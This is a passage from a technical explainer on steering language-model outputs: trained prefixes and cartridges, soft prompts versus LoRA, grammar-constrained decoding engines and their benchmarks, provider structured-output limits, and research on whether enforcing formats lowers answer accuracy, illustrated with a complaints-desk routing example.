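A trained prefix can also carry information. The complaints desk might want every reply to draw on its repair manuals, but keeping 100,000 tokens of manuals in the attention memory takes a lot of space. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu et al., 2025) replaces the text with a much smaller set of trained keys and values, called a cartridge.

They prepare the training data by dividing the documents into chunks and having the model write questions and answers about each one. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025), a follow-up study, describes this as the model quizzing itself. The same frozen model then processes each conversation twice, once with the original chunk and once with the cartridge Z. Training adjusts only Z to reduce

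KL( p(next token | chunk, conversation) ‖ p(next token | Z, conversation) ),

where KL measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. Imitating a model that has the text in front of it is a realistic goal for a prefix, because the ordinary attention memory of the text is itself a prefix that produces the desired behaviour. The cartridge only has to do the same job in less space.

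On difficult tests with long documents, a model did as well with cartridges as with the full text, with 38.6 times less memory and 26.4 times the server throughput. One cartridge covered 484,000 tokens for a model that could normally accept 128,000. Separately trained cartridges also worked together without further training.

*Cartridges at Scale* (2026), which extends the method to large document collections, reports typical compression of 10 to 100 times. At 50 times compression, the desk's manuals would take up 2,000 positions. The desk would have to retrain the cartridge whenever a manual changed, so the method suits stable documents that many requests use.

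### Training with rewards, and the alternatives

Xu and colleagues train soft prompts without example answers. For each mathematics problem, the frozen model writes four solutions with a given soft prompt, and a program checks the final answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the prompt to make the better solutions more likely. An optional second reward encourages different soft prompts to produce recognisably different solutions. A small classifier predicts which prompt produced each solution, and the reward is higher when the prediction is correct.

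Their experiments also compare soft prompts with written ones. GPT-5.4 wrote the starting prompts, each describing a strategy such as dividing a problem into cases. The table gives the average percentage of correct solutions on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and MATH-500, a harder set:

| Model and test | No prompt | Written prompts | Soft prompts | Soft prompts, both rewards | Whole model trained |
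|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 53.4 | 56.9 | 66.9 | 67.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 32.9 | 34.4 | 34.8 | 42.3 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 59.7 | 53.5 | 72.0 | 76.1 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 30.0 | 27.5 | 43.5 | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 55.4 | 56.2 | 60.9 | 64.2 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 40.2 | 41.0 | 65.3 |

The trained soft prompts clearly outperformed the prompts they started from. This is weaker evidence that soft prompts outperform written instructions in general, because nobody had tuned the starting prompts for accuracy and the two larger models had not been trained to follow instructions. The gains were also uneven. According to the paper's text, soft prompts raised the smallest model's success rate on AMC, a set of competition problems, from 46 to 69 per cent. But in the paper's table, the untrained model scores 68 and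 the fully trained model scores 46.

Training the whole model gave the highest average in every row, and its lead over soft prompts grew with model size. Lester and colleagues had found that the lead shrank with size, but on different tasks and with a model larger than any of these. Soft prompts compared better when only one of four solutions had to be correct, and Qwen3-4B then scored 69.2 on MATH-500 with either method. Training soft prompts also took only a sixth to a third of the resources.

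The choice of loss made a large difference. When Xu and colleagues trained soft prompts for Qwen2.5-1.5B on worked solutions, the model's MATH-500 average fell below its no-prompt score, to 28.5. When they trained with both rewards, a single soft prompt per problem reached 40.3. Training a soft prompt to imitate good examples may therefore be a poor choice when a program can check the result, as it can with the desk's categories.

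The main alternative for anyone with access to the weights is low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA. It leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains a small correction to some of them, stored as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a correction of rank 4 has 2 × 4 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers. A soft prompt of 20 vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, is 2.5 times as large. LoRA can alter the matrices that produce the attention scores, so the limit on prefixes does not apply to it, and it takes up no positions in the input.

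Few studies directly compare soft prompts with LoRA on current models. Xu and colleagues did not include LoRA. Li and Liang compared prefix tuning with adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted between the frozen ones. Prefixes scored an average of 4.1 BLEU points higher at equal size, but the test used the older GPT-2. Petrov and colleagues found that fine-tuning could teach a new task that a prefix could not, even with the same number of trainable parameters. A desk that can train a soft prompt can usually train a LoRA correction on the same examples, and it should test both against its best written instruction before choosing.

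## Turning an output format into a grammar and enforcing it

Soft prompts and LoRA corrections can make a valid category more likely, but the complaints desk's routing program needs a valid one every time. Constrained decoding can provide this if someone describes the format in rules that software can check after every token. The desk first has to choose a type of rule that can express its format.

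### Regular expressions and finite-state machines

A regular expression is a compact pattern that describes a set of strings. Suppose the desk starts with a trial list of only three categories: billing, delivery and damage. This pattern matches every complete record:

`\{"category":"(billing|delivery|damage)","urgent":(true|false)\}`

The vertical bars separate alternatives, and the backslashes mark the braces as ordinary characters. The pattern matches exactly six strings. Other symbols express repetition. For example, `[0-9]+` matches one or more digits.

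Software can check a string against such a pattern with a finite-state machine. The machine has a fixed set of states, including a start state and one or more accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each allowed combination of state and character. If the table has no entry for a character in the current state, the pattern forbids that character at that point. After `{"category":"`, the desk's machine is in a state that allows only "b" or "d". After "d" it allows "e" or "a", and after "de" it allows only the rest of "delivery". The machine never has to reread the text, because its current state determines what can come next.

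### Nested structures

Some formats allow a structure to contain others of the same kind. The desk might want to store email threads in which every message has a list of replies, and every reply has its own list. In JSON, each list opens and closes with a square bracket, so the software has to keep track of how many lists are open.

A finite-state machine can't match nested brackets to unlimited depth. Suppose a machine with 100 states reads 100 opening brackets. Counting the start, it has been at 101 depths, so it was in the same state at two of them. From that state on, it treats the two depths identically, so if it accepts the right number of closing brackets for one, it wrongly accepts that number for the other.

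A context-free grammar solves the problem with rules that can refer to themselves:

`message = "{" text "[" message* "]" "}"`

The asterisk means "any number of", and this simplified rule omits commas and field names. Software checks text against the grammar with a pushdown automaton, which is a finite-state machine with a stack that can grow as deep as the nesting. When one rule refers to another, the automaton records on the stack where to return, and it removes that record once the inner rule is complete.

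OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that the company converts schemas into context-free grammars for this reason. Its example is a web page built from components that contain other components. If a format has a maximum nesting depth, a regular expression can spell out every level, though the pattern quickly becomes long. The desk's record has no nesting, so a regular expression is enough.

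### From a schema to a sampled token

Developers rarely write these rules by hand. They usually write a schema in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing JSON data, and a grammar engine translates it. The trial version of the desk's schema is:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "category": {"enum": ["billing", "delivery", "damage"]},
    "urgent": {"type": "boolean"}
  },
  "required": ["category", "urgent"],
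  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The keyword "enum" introduces a list of permitted values, and the last line forbids extra fields. The rest of the process is automatic:

1. The engine compiles the schema into a grammar and a parser, the program that tracks the current position in the grammar.
2. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary.
3. The engine finds every token that could come next and still leave a way to complete a valid record. The resulting list of permitted and forbidden tokens is called a mask.
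4. The software sets the logits of all forbidden tokens to minus infinity.
5. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.
6. The software samples a token.
7. The parser advances by the characters in that token, and the process returns to step 2.

The mask also applies to the end-of-text token. The engine permits it only when the record is complete, so the model can't stop halfway through.

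In step 5, the exponential of minus infinity is zero, so forbidden tokens get zero probability. If A is the set of permitted tokens and p(w) is the original probability of token w, the new probability of each permitted token is

p′(w) = p(w) / sum of p(v) over all tokens v in A.

Suppose the output so far is `{"category":"` and each category is a single token. A customer has asked for their money back, and the model gives its highest probability to "refund", which isn't on the list:

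| Token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.40 | 0 |
| billing | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| delivery | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| damage | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| all others | 0.10 | 0 |

The permitted tokens had a total probability of 0.50, so each one's probability doubles. If the software always takes the top token, the record will contain "billing" instead of "refund".

After the category, the parser permits only the text that leads to the urgent flag, and then "true" or "false". The finished record doesn't show later reviewers that half of the model's probability was on forbidden tokens. An instruction that lists the categories should reduce that share, which helps because the mask works best when it rarely has to change anything. The desk's full list also has an "other" category for messages that don't fit.

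### Tokens that don't match grammar symbols

A grammar is written in terms of symbols such as quotation marks, field names and numbers, while a model produces tokens. The boundaries often differ. Moskal, Nori and colleagues, in *LLGuidance*, show how the tokeniser of a Llama model divides this string into 12 tokens:

`{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}`

The single token `":"` covers three steps in the grammar, because it closes the field name, adds the colon and opens the value. The word "ULTIMATE" takes three tokens.

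An engine therefore has to check every character of a token, and may have to follow the token from one grammar rule into the next. It must also permit tokens that are only part of a valid value. At the start of the desk's category, it should permit "billing", as well as "b", "d" and "del" if the vocabulary has them. After "billing", it should permit a token such as `","`, which ends the value and starts the next field name.

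A fragment may also fit several grammar symbols at once. *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023) gives an example from Python, where "de" could become "def", which begins a function definition, or a name such as "default". The engine has to keep both possibilities open until later characters distinguish them.

### Finding the permitted tokens quickly

The obvious way to build a mask is to test every token in the vocabulary at every step, which for the Llama 3.1 models means about 128,000 tests per token of output. In *XGrammar*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) measured 65.8 milliseconds per mask for a basic pushdown automaton that worked this way. In another of their tests, the model itself took only about 6 milliseconds per token.

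A simpler alternative is to sample a token, check it and try again if it is invalid. But Moskal and colleagues point out that the model's next run can't begin until a valid token is found, and in the worst case the software goes through the entire vocabulary. An engine that computes the whole mask can work on the processor while the model runs on the graphics card, so the mask adds almost no delay if it is ready before the model finishes. They put the time available for computing the mask at 0.1 to 10 milliseconds, depending on the model, the hardware and the number of simultaneous requests.

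Before generation starts, Outlines, the library that Willard and Louf describe, finds the tokens that the finite-state machine could read from each of its states and stores them in an index. Their example is a pattern for decimal numbers with a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the index permits everything except "A". After ".2" it permits only "42" and "1", because a number can't have a second decimal point. During generation, the library finds the permitted tokens with a single lookup, and the average lookup time doesn't grow with the vocabulary. But a complicated pattern can have many states, and the library has to prepare all of them before the model generates the first token.

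This approach doesn't transfer directly to context-free grammars, since a stack of unlimited depth has infinitely many possible contents. XGrammar handles this by dividing tokens into two groups. For most tokens, the automaton's position in the current rule determines whether they are valid, so the engine can store those answers in advance. The others run past the end of the current rule, and their validity depends on the rest of the stack. For a JSON grammar and Llama 3.1, Dong and colleagues found only 1,134 such tokens. By checking in advance what text could follow each rule, they reduced the number to 120. These methods, along with simplifying the automaton, cut the time per mask from 65.8 to 0.018 milliseconds.

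**llguidance**, developed at Microsoft Research, computes its masks during generation and stores very little beforehand. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. Moskal and colleagues give an example with 12 tokens and a pattern that permits only digits. Five of the tokens start with "a", so one failed check on that letter removes all five. Accepting "1", "10", "103" and "108" takes four more checks, and a sixth, which fails on the "e" after "1", removes "1e", "1e1" and "1e2".

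The tree helps less inside free text, such as the body of a reply, because nearly every token is valid and there are few branches to remove. There, llguidance prepares masks for large groups of ordinary text tokens and adds a whole group at once if the grammar permits all of it. In a test on about two million masks, each took around 0.05 milliseconds on average. The 1.6 per cent of masks that suited neither method took 24 per cent of the total time.

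These descriptions can go out of date quickly. According to *GRID* (2026), recent versions of Outlines pass context-free grammars to llguidance by default, so comparing the two may mean testing the same parser twice.

### Measured speed

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) timed several engines with Llama-3.1-8B on one graphics card, using schemas for function calls. The model took 15.4 milliseconds per token without a grammar, 30.3 with Outlines, and 30.0 with the grammar module of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. With Guidance, the Microsoft library whose redesigned core is llguidance, it took only 6.4 milliseconds per token. Outlines also needed 3.5 seconds to compile a typical schema.

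Guidance was faster than using no grammar because it skips forced text. Once the desk's model has produced "delivery", the characters `","urgent":` must follow, so the software can insert them without using the model to choose them. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) reports the same effect with a newer engine, which needed 226 runs of the model instead of 343 for six data-extraction tasks. Skipping forced text helps most in formats with long fixed field names and short values.

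Newer measurements suggest that the remaining slowdown is small on a busy server too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a JSON constraint slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27 in two 8-billion-weight models on the serving program vLLM. The researchers had predicted that it would at least halve throughput. If the desk's record is 12 tokens long and each token takes 6.3 milliseconds, the larger factor adds about 20 milliseconds.

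Compilation matters more when the format changes with every request. An AI agent might have access to hundreds of tools, each with its own schema, and use a different selection each time. In *XGrammar-2*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 requests that each drew 100 tools at random from a pool of 1,908. No two requests could share a complete grammar, but the engine could reuse about 80 per cent of the parts. By storing parts instead of whole grammars and preparing masks only when needed, XGrammar-2 cut compilation time on a set of function calls from over 1,000 milliseconds to about 10. In a separate test of complete requests, generation took at most 6 per cent longer than without constraints.

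Long lists of permitted values involve a similar choice between doing work before generation and during it. In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026), llguidance compiled a list of 10,000 values in 24 milliseconds but took 73 to 141 microseconds per mask across the lists tested. XGrammar took 5 to 10 microseconds per mask, and an automaton built specially for lists took 0.65 microseconds. The desk would not notice any of these differences with five categories.

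Most of these comparisons come from people who built one of the engines, and their own engine usually wins. JSONSchemaBench, for example, shares several authors with llguidance. Results also vary with the grammar. Li and colleagues measured llguidance delays of 0.25 to over 1 millisecond per token on tool-calling formats, while its developers report 0.05 milliseconds for JSON schemas. The desk should time the engines on its own schema and server.

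### How much of a schema an engine enforces

An engine can accept a schema without enforcing all of it. To measure this, Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, most of them from real software projects, and defined three kinds of coverage:

- declared coverage: the share of schemas that the engine processes without an error
- empirical coverage: the share for which the output in the test was also valid
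- true coverage: the share for which the engine permits every valid output and no invalid one

Sampling cannot establish true coverage, because most schemas permit infinitely many outputs. The table shows declared and empirical coverage as percentages. The medium GitHub schemas have 30 to 100 fields, and the hard ones 100 to 500.

| Engine | Function calls | GitHub, medium | GitHub, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
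| None, instruction only | 100 / 90 | 100 / 38 | 100 / 13 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 | 79 / 69 | 60 / 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 / 95 | 77 / 57 | 61 / 39 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 79 / 52 | 69 / 28 |
| Outlines | 99 / 95 | 72 / 29 | 47 / 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 | 13 / 12 | 9 / 9 |

OpenAI's service rejected most of the hard schemas but almost always produced valid output for those it accepted. XGrammar accepted 69 per cent of the hard schemas but produced valid output for fewer than half of those it accepted. For the desk, a rejection is the better failure because a developer sees it before the system goes live.

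Some of the failures were timeouts rather than the result of wrong masks. The test produced one output per schema and allowed 40 seconds for compilation and 40 for generation, and Outlines often ran out of time. The open-source engines ran with a model of only 1 billion weights, so their results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. All the results date from early 2025, and several of the engines have changed considerably since then.

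A second test used the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features. An engine is under-constrained if it permits invalid output and over-constrained if it blocks valid output. XGrammar had compilation errors in 3 categories and permitted invalid output in 38. Guidance had compilation errors in 25 categories and permitted invalid output in 1.

Wrongly blocked output is harder to detect, because everything the model does produce still passes validation. In *Comparing the Quality of Structured Generation Engines*, Picard looked for both mistakes by comparing the masks of three engines on 5,047 schemas. When the engines disagreed about a token, Picard let an engine that permitted it finish the output, then checked the result with a validator. For example, if a schema requires a date, an engine that permits a slash after "2026" may finish with "2026/05/26", which is invalid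 because the standard requires hyphens.

| Engine | Schemas rejected | Tokens wrongly permitted | Tokens wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| dotjson | 403 | 0 | 0 |
| llguidance | 424 | 429 | 1,470,773 |
| XGrammar | 38 | 3,417,108 | 90,877 |

Picard works for .txt, the company that sells dotjson. The totals leave out millions of disagreements that the company classified as deliberate design choices, including 3.4 million for its own engine. The method also can't detect a mistake that all three engines make. Many of the blocked tokens may be ones a model would hardly ever choose, so the totals don't measure how much harm the errors cause. Still, XGrammar shows the same pattern as in the earlier test, rejecting few schemas and leaving some of their rules unenforced.

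The desk can catch wrongly permitted output by running every record through an ordinary JSON Schema validator. It can look for wrongly blocked output by feeding the engine records known to be valid and checking that the engine permits each one.

### What providers offer

A company that uses a model over the internet normally gets the provider's engine. When OpenAI introduced its schema option in August 2024, it published results from its own test of complicated schemas. GPT-4 from June 2023 scored under 40 per cent. A new GPT-4o model, which OpenAI had trained to understand such schemas, scored 93 per cent, and adding constrained decoding raised this to 100. The first increase reflects both the special training and a generally better model, while the last seven points came from the mask. These figures are now dated, but combining training with masking is still sensible. By May 2025, according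 to Moskal and colleagues, OpenAI had switched to llguidance.

Anthropic's current documentation describes which parts of JSON Schema its service can enforce. An unsupported feature causes an error message instead of being ignored. The table gives some requirements the desk might have and ways to work around the limits:

| Requirement | What the service lacks | Possible solution |
|---|---|---|
| A priority from 1 to 5 | Minimum and maximum values | List the five numbers |
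| A reply of at most 1,000 characters | Limits on text length | Check the length afterwards |
| At least two contact details | Minimum list lengths above 1 | Use two required fields |
| Replies nested to any depth | Recursive schemas | Write out a fixed number of levels |

The service also limits each request to 20 tools with enforced schemas, 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters that accept more than one type. Each optional parameter roughly doubles the number of states in part of the grammar, so ten of them could make that part about a thousand times larger. A schema within these limits can still be too complex, and compilation stops after at most 180 seconds. Anthropic recommends making parameters required where possible and flattening nested structures.

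The first request with a new schema is slower because the service has to compile the schema into a grammar. The service keeps the grammar for 24 hours after its last use. It has to compile again if the structure of the schema changes, but not if only the descriptions do. Customers should keep health information out of the schema, because the stored copy doesn't have the same protection as messages.

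Even a schema that compiles doesn't guarantee a matching response in every case. Anthropic lists three exceptions:

- **Refusal.** If the model declines a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. The response still has the status code for success, so a program has to check the separate field that gives the reason for stopping.
- **Length limit.** If the response reaches its maximum number of tokens, the record may break off in the middle.
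- **Capitalisation.** A value from a list may come back with different capitals, such as "Conversation Topic 3" instead of "Conversation topic 3". The response gives no sign of an error.

The desk can handle the third problem by using lower-case, one-word categories and ignoring capitals when it compares them. It should retry a refusal or an incomplete record, or send it to a person. Anthropic warns that a schema field for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and advises asking for a short explanation instead. In 2024, OpenAI had recommended a reasoning field as a way to improve answers.

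Access can also depend on the platform. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* says the feature is off there until an organisation changes its policy settings.

### Valid form and useless content

If every mask is correct and generation finishes normally, the output is certain to follow the grammar, but whether the record is true depends on the model. Dong and colleagues report that XGrammar raised "accuracy" on function calls from 62 to 100 per cent, but they measured only whether the syntax was correct. A call to the wrong function, or with an invented order number, would count as a success. The evidence is mixed on whether masking makes such errors more or less common.

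The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the output will finish. At every step the engine leaves a way to complete the record, but the model may never take it. JSON normally permits any amount of blank space between symbols, and a text field can go on indefinitely, so a model can get stuck adding spaces or repeating a phrase while every token remains valid.

Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by Willison, described this problem when the company launched its schema option. He wrote that failures under constrained decoding are rarer than ordinary format errors but "more catastrophic". The customer may wait a minute for the response to reach its token limit and then has to pay for all the useless tokens. Sanders suggested that for very difficult schemas, some developers might prefer frequent but quick failures.

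The desk can avoid most of this by keeping the record short. The record's category and flag contain no free text, and if the desk runs its own engine, it can use a grammar that forbids optional spaces. The longest of the six trial records is then 38 characters, and the grammar rules out an endless one. The reply to the customer needs free text, so the desk could generate it in a separate request with its own token limit. A provider's engine may permit extra spaces, but limiting the record to about 50 tokens would stop a loop within a second or so.

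## Does enforcing a format make the answers worse?

A grammar ensures that the complaints desk's routing program can read every record. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether it also makes the records less accurate. The question is hard to test because requiring JSON usually changes the prompt and where the model writes its reasoning, as well as masking some of its tokens.

### The 2024 dispute

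Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. They compared free text with an instruction to use a format, with JSON mode (a provider setting that makes the model return JSON) and with a two-step method that converts a free-text answer afterwards. To limit the effect of wording, they averaged results over nine combinations of task and format descriptions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, when the models had only an instruction:

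| Model | Free text | JSON, any fields | JSON, specified fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

Specifying the fields greatly lowered the scores of three of the models, but no mask was active in these runs. Broken syntax probably explains much of Claude 3 Haiku's drop, since 60 per cent of its JSON outputs on these problems failed to parse.

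JSON mode did particularly badly on a task called Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names. Every JSON-mode response from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning came too late to help. On the classification tasks, which are closer to the desk's work, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better.

The company .txt, which makes Outlines and sells structured generation, published a reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. Kurt pointed out that a JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B contained the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields, while the free-text prompt did describe its format. Kurt also objected to using a second model to extract answers from free text. On one set of recorded Last Letter responses, a strict search pattern found the right answer in 35 per cent, the second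 model in 57 per cent and a more flexible pattern in 61 per cent.

Kurt then reran the task with a prompt that described the JSON fields, put reasoning first and included a worked example. Llama 3 8B scored 73 per cent with this prompt alone and 77 per cent after adding a mask. The test has 150 questions, so the difference is six answers, which is only weak evidence that masking helps but does count against a large loss in accuracy. In the original chart, JSON mode had scored under 10 per cent on this task and free text about 70.

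One of the original experiments also supports Kurt. Tam and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's schema option, which does use a mask. On GSM8K it scored 94.6 per cent in free text, 87.2 with a format instruction and 91.7 with the schema enforced. Enforcing the schema also beat the instruction on the other two reasoning tasks, by 0.3 and 1.3 points.

### Separating the request from the mask

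In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, science and logic problems, keeping the prompt the same while switching the mask on and off. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by a further 1.6 points. The mask raised the share of outputs in the correct format from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent.

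Part of the loss seems to come from a change in how much the models write. The structured output was shorter than the free-text answer to the same question in 71 per cent of cases. Correct answers became wrong least often when the length stayed about the same, and more than 40 per cent of the time when it changed most.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, divide constraints into three types:

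- A format constraint fixes the shape of the output, such as a category field that can contain any text.
- A validity constraint also excludes answers that cannot be right, such as any category outside the desk's list.
- A reasoning constraint restricts how the model works towards its answer, for example by making it begin with "Let's think step by step".

The tests covered ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion weights, and one of the methods used an eleventh model to extract answers. The table gives accuracy on Last Letter when a model reasoned in free text and then gave its answer in JSON. The prompt is the same across each row, and the validity constraint requires exactly four letters.

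| Model | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

The format constraint changed little because these models already followed the format. The validity constraint corrected some real mistakes. In one case, the model listed the letters o, y, a and a in its reasoning but answered "oya". When the constraint required four letters, it answered "oyaa". Other corrections only removed spaces, which ordinary code could do.

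Reasoning constraints had mixed results. On problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, the forced opening raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 81.9 to 84.3 per cent but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's from 62.2 to 55.6 per cent.

Where a model reasoned could matter far more than the mask. Llama 3 8B scored 2.0 per cent on Last Letter when it had to reason inside a JSON field, even with both constraints, and 71.0 per cent when it reasoned in free text first. The difference was much smaller for Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 93.3 per cent inside the field and 95.7 per cent with free text first.

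Strict grading inflates some of the gains from masking. Gemma 2 9B scored 0 on GSM8K when it had to reason in JSON without a mask, and 86.7 with format and validity constraints. But Nguyen and colleagues counted any output in the wrong format as an error, even correct JSON inside code-block markers, which a line of code could remove.

### Why masking cannot make a permitted answer less likely

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking does no harm under certain conditions. Keep the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed, and suppose the correct answer consists of the tokens s(1) to s(T). Without a mask, its probability is the product of the probabilities of those tokens:

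P(answer) = p(s(1)) × p(s(2)) × … × p(s(T)).

Masking divides each of these by Z(t), the total probability of the tokens permitted at that step. The answer's new probability is therefore

P′(answer) = P(answer) / (Z(1) × Z(2) × … × Z(T)).

No Z(t) can be greater than 1, so P′(answer) is at least as large as P(answer). If the correct answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, its probability without a mask is 0.4. If the mask removes tokens with a total probability of 0.2 at the first step and none at the second, the answer's probability rises to 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

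The same conclusion holds if the software always takes the top-scoring token, because a correct token that scores highest in the whole vocabulary also scores highest among the permitted tokens.

The proof requires the grammar to permit the correct answer. A category list without "other" fails this condition for any complaint that doesn't fit the listed categories. The mask must also leave the model's reasoning unchanged, which isn't guaranteed if the model reasons inside the JSON.

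The proof also doesn't cover different ways of expressing the same answer. If "14" and "The answer is 14" both count as correct and the grammar permits only "14", the total probability of a correct answer can fall. In an experiment with film reviews, the prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative", and restricting the output to those two words left Qwen3-4B's accuracy at 92.6 per cent. When the grammar permitted only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad", accuracy fell to 83.4 per cent. The category names in the desk's prompt should therefore exactly match those in its grammar.

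### How masking can reverse a preference

The proof compares masking with a single unmasked attempt. The desk could instead sample complete outputs without masking until one is valid. This keeps the model's relative probabilities for the valid outputs, which step-by-step masking may change.

Suppose AB and CD are the only valid strings. The model starts with A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. It then produces B after A with probability 0.1, and D after C with probability 0.9.

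| Output | One unmasked attempt | Resampling until valid | Step-by-step masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 6% | 14% | 60% |
| CD | 36% | 86% | 40% |
| Invalid | 58% | 0% | 0% |

Masking permits both A and C at the first step, so their probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4. After A, only B is permitted, so its probability rises from 0.1 to 1. Both valid strings become more likely than in one unmasked attempt, as the proof requires, but AB is now more likely than CD.

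Enforcing a format can make a model choose the wrong answer. Suppose a complaints desk allows the categories "delivery" and "fault", which the model writes as the tokens "de" + "livery" and "fa" + "ult". A customer reports a broken washing machine, and the model rates "defective" as the most likely category, but it isn't on the list. Once the model has written "de", the mask that blocks disallowed tokens forces it to finish with "delivery", although "fault" is the right answer. Always taking the most likely token makes the result worse, because the model then chooses "delivery" every time.

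Resampling divides the probability of every valid string by the same number, here 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.42, while masking divides the probability of AB by 0.1 and that of CD by 0.9. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, explain that a mask checks whether a token can still lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to produce one from there. Resampling avoids this problem and takes only 2.4 attempts on average in this example, but it needs many more when valid outputs are rare.

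### Valid records with wrong answers

Some experiments do show large losses from masking. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 1 to 14 billion weights on MATH-500. Describing the JSON format in the prompt lowered scores by at most 5.2 points. Masking lowered them by a further 9.4 to 27.6 points, far more than Lee and colleagues found.

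The scoring probably explains much of the difference. This comparison counted a correct answer in any format, so an unmasked model could ignore the JSON instruction, reason freely and still get credit. In the main experiment, Reddy and colleagues required answers to be both correct and valid. By that standard, the largest model scored 47.0 per cent with prompting alone and 47.6 with a mask. A routing program that can't read invalid records would therefore have lost nothing by using the mask, although a better method could have recovered many more correct answers.

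Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found a similar pattern in three models with fewer than 2 billion weights. Across simple problems in arithmetic, logic and other areas, enforcing a schema had these effects:

| Measure | JSON instruction only | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answer | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Correct and usable | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

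The share of correct and usable outputs barely changed, but most of the remaining failures became harder to detect. The desk can retry an unreadable record, but a valid record with the wrong category goes to the wrong department. The desk should measure accuracy and validity separately, because the number of valid records may rise while the number of correct ones falls. The effect varied by model, and one of the three models, SmolLM2, gave more correct answers with the schema enforced.

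Ray also asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to create calendar entries. All 200 were valid with or without a mask, but the share that would schedule the right meeting fell from 91.5 per cent without the mask to 48.0 per cent with it. One request for a 30-minute meeting produced an entry for 180 minutes.

Masking alone should not have caused this drop. If almost all of a model's outputs already satisfy a schema, a correct mask changes almost none of them. The engine may have blocked text that the schema allows, for instance by requiring a certain field order, or another setting may have differed between the runs. Ray doesn't identify a cause, but all 104 failures included a wrong duration, which suggests a specific fault more than a general loss of ability.

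A mask caused a clearer failure in GPT-5.4 nano, whose accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 59 points with an XML grammar. The model wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged. JSON caused no such loss, and Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model for structured output mainly in JSON. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7 per cent on a prompt where GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5, so a newer model can handle a grammar worse than its predecessor.

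### Reasoning or drafting first

The simplest remedy is to let the model reason in free text and apply the mask only to the final record. Nguyen and colleagues did this for the Last Letter results above, switching the mask on when the model would otherwise have ended its response. The method added fewer than 15 tokens in their tests.

The work can also be split into two requests, one to solve the problem and another to format the answer. Lee and colleagues compared this approach with formatting in a single pass across 72 combinations of model, task and format. Splitting the work significantly improved accuracy in 42 combinations and worsened it in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. Switching on a model's thinking mode, in which it writes hidden reasoning before its answer, raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average but significantly lowered it in 11 combinations.

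The order of reasoning and formatting also matters when the format is only requested in the prompt. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 difficult mathematics problems. It solved 54 per cent when it had to reason inside a detailed JSON structure, 82 per cent when it reasoned first and then wrote the JSON, and 89 per cent in free text.

Reddy and colleagues propose a method for outputs that must follow the format from the first token. A model writes an unconstrained draft, then the same model or another one reads the draft and writes the final output with a mask enforcing the format. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of a model with 1 billion weights from 15.24 to 39.04 per cent, and of one with 14 billion from 86.4 to 95.2 per cent. The average over six models and four tasks rose from 32.9 to 43.5.

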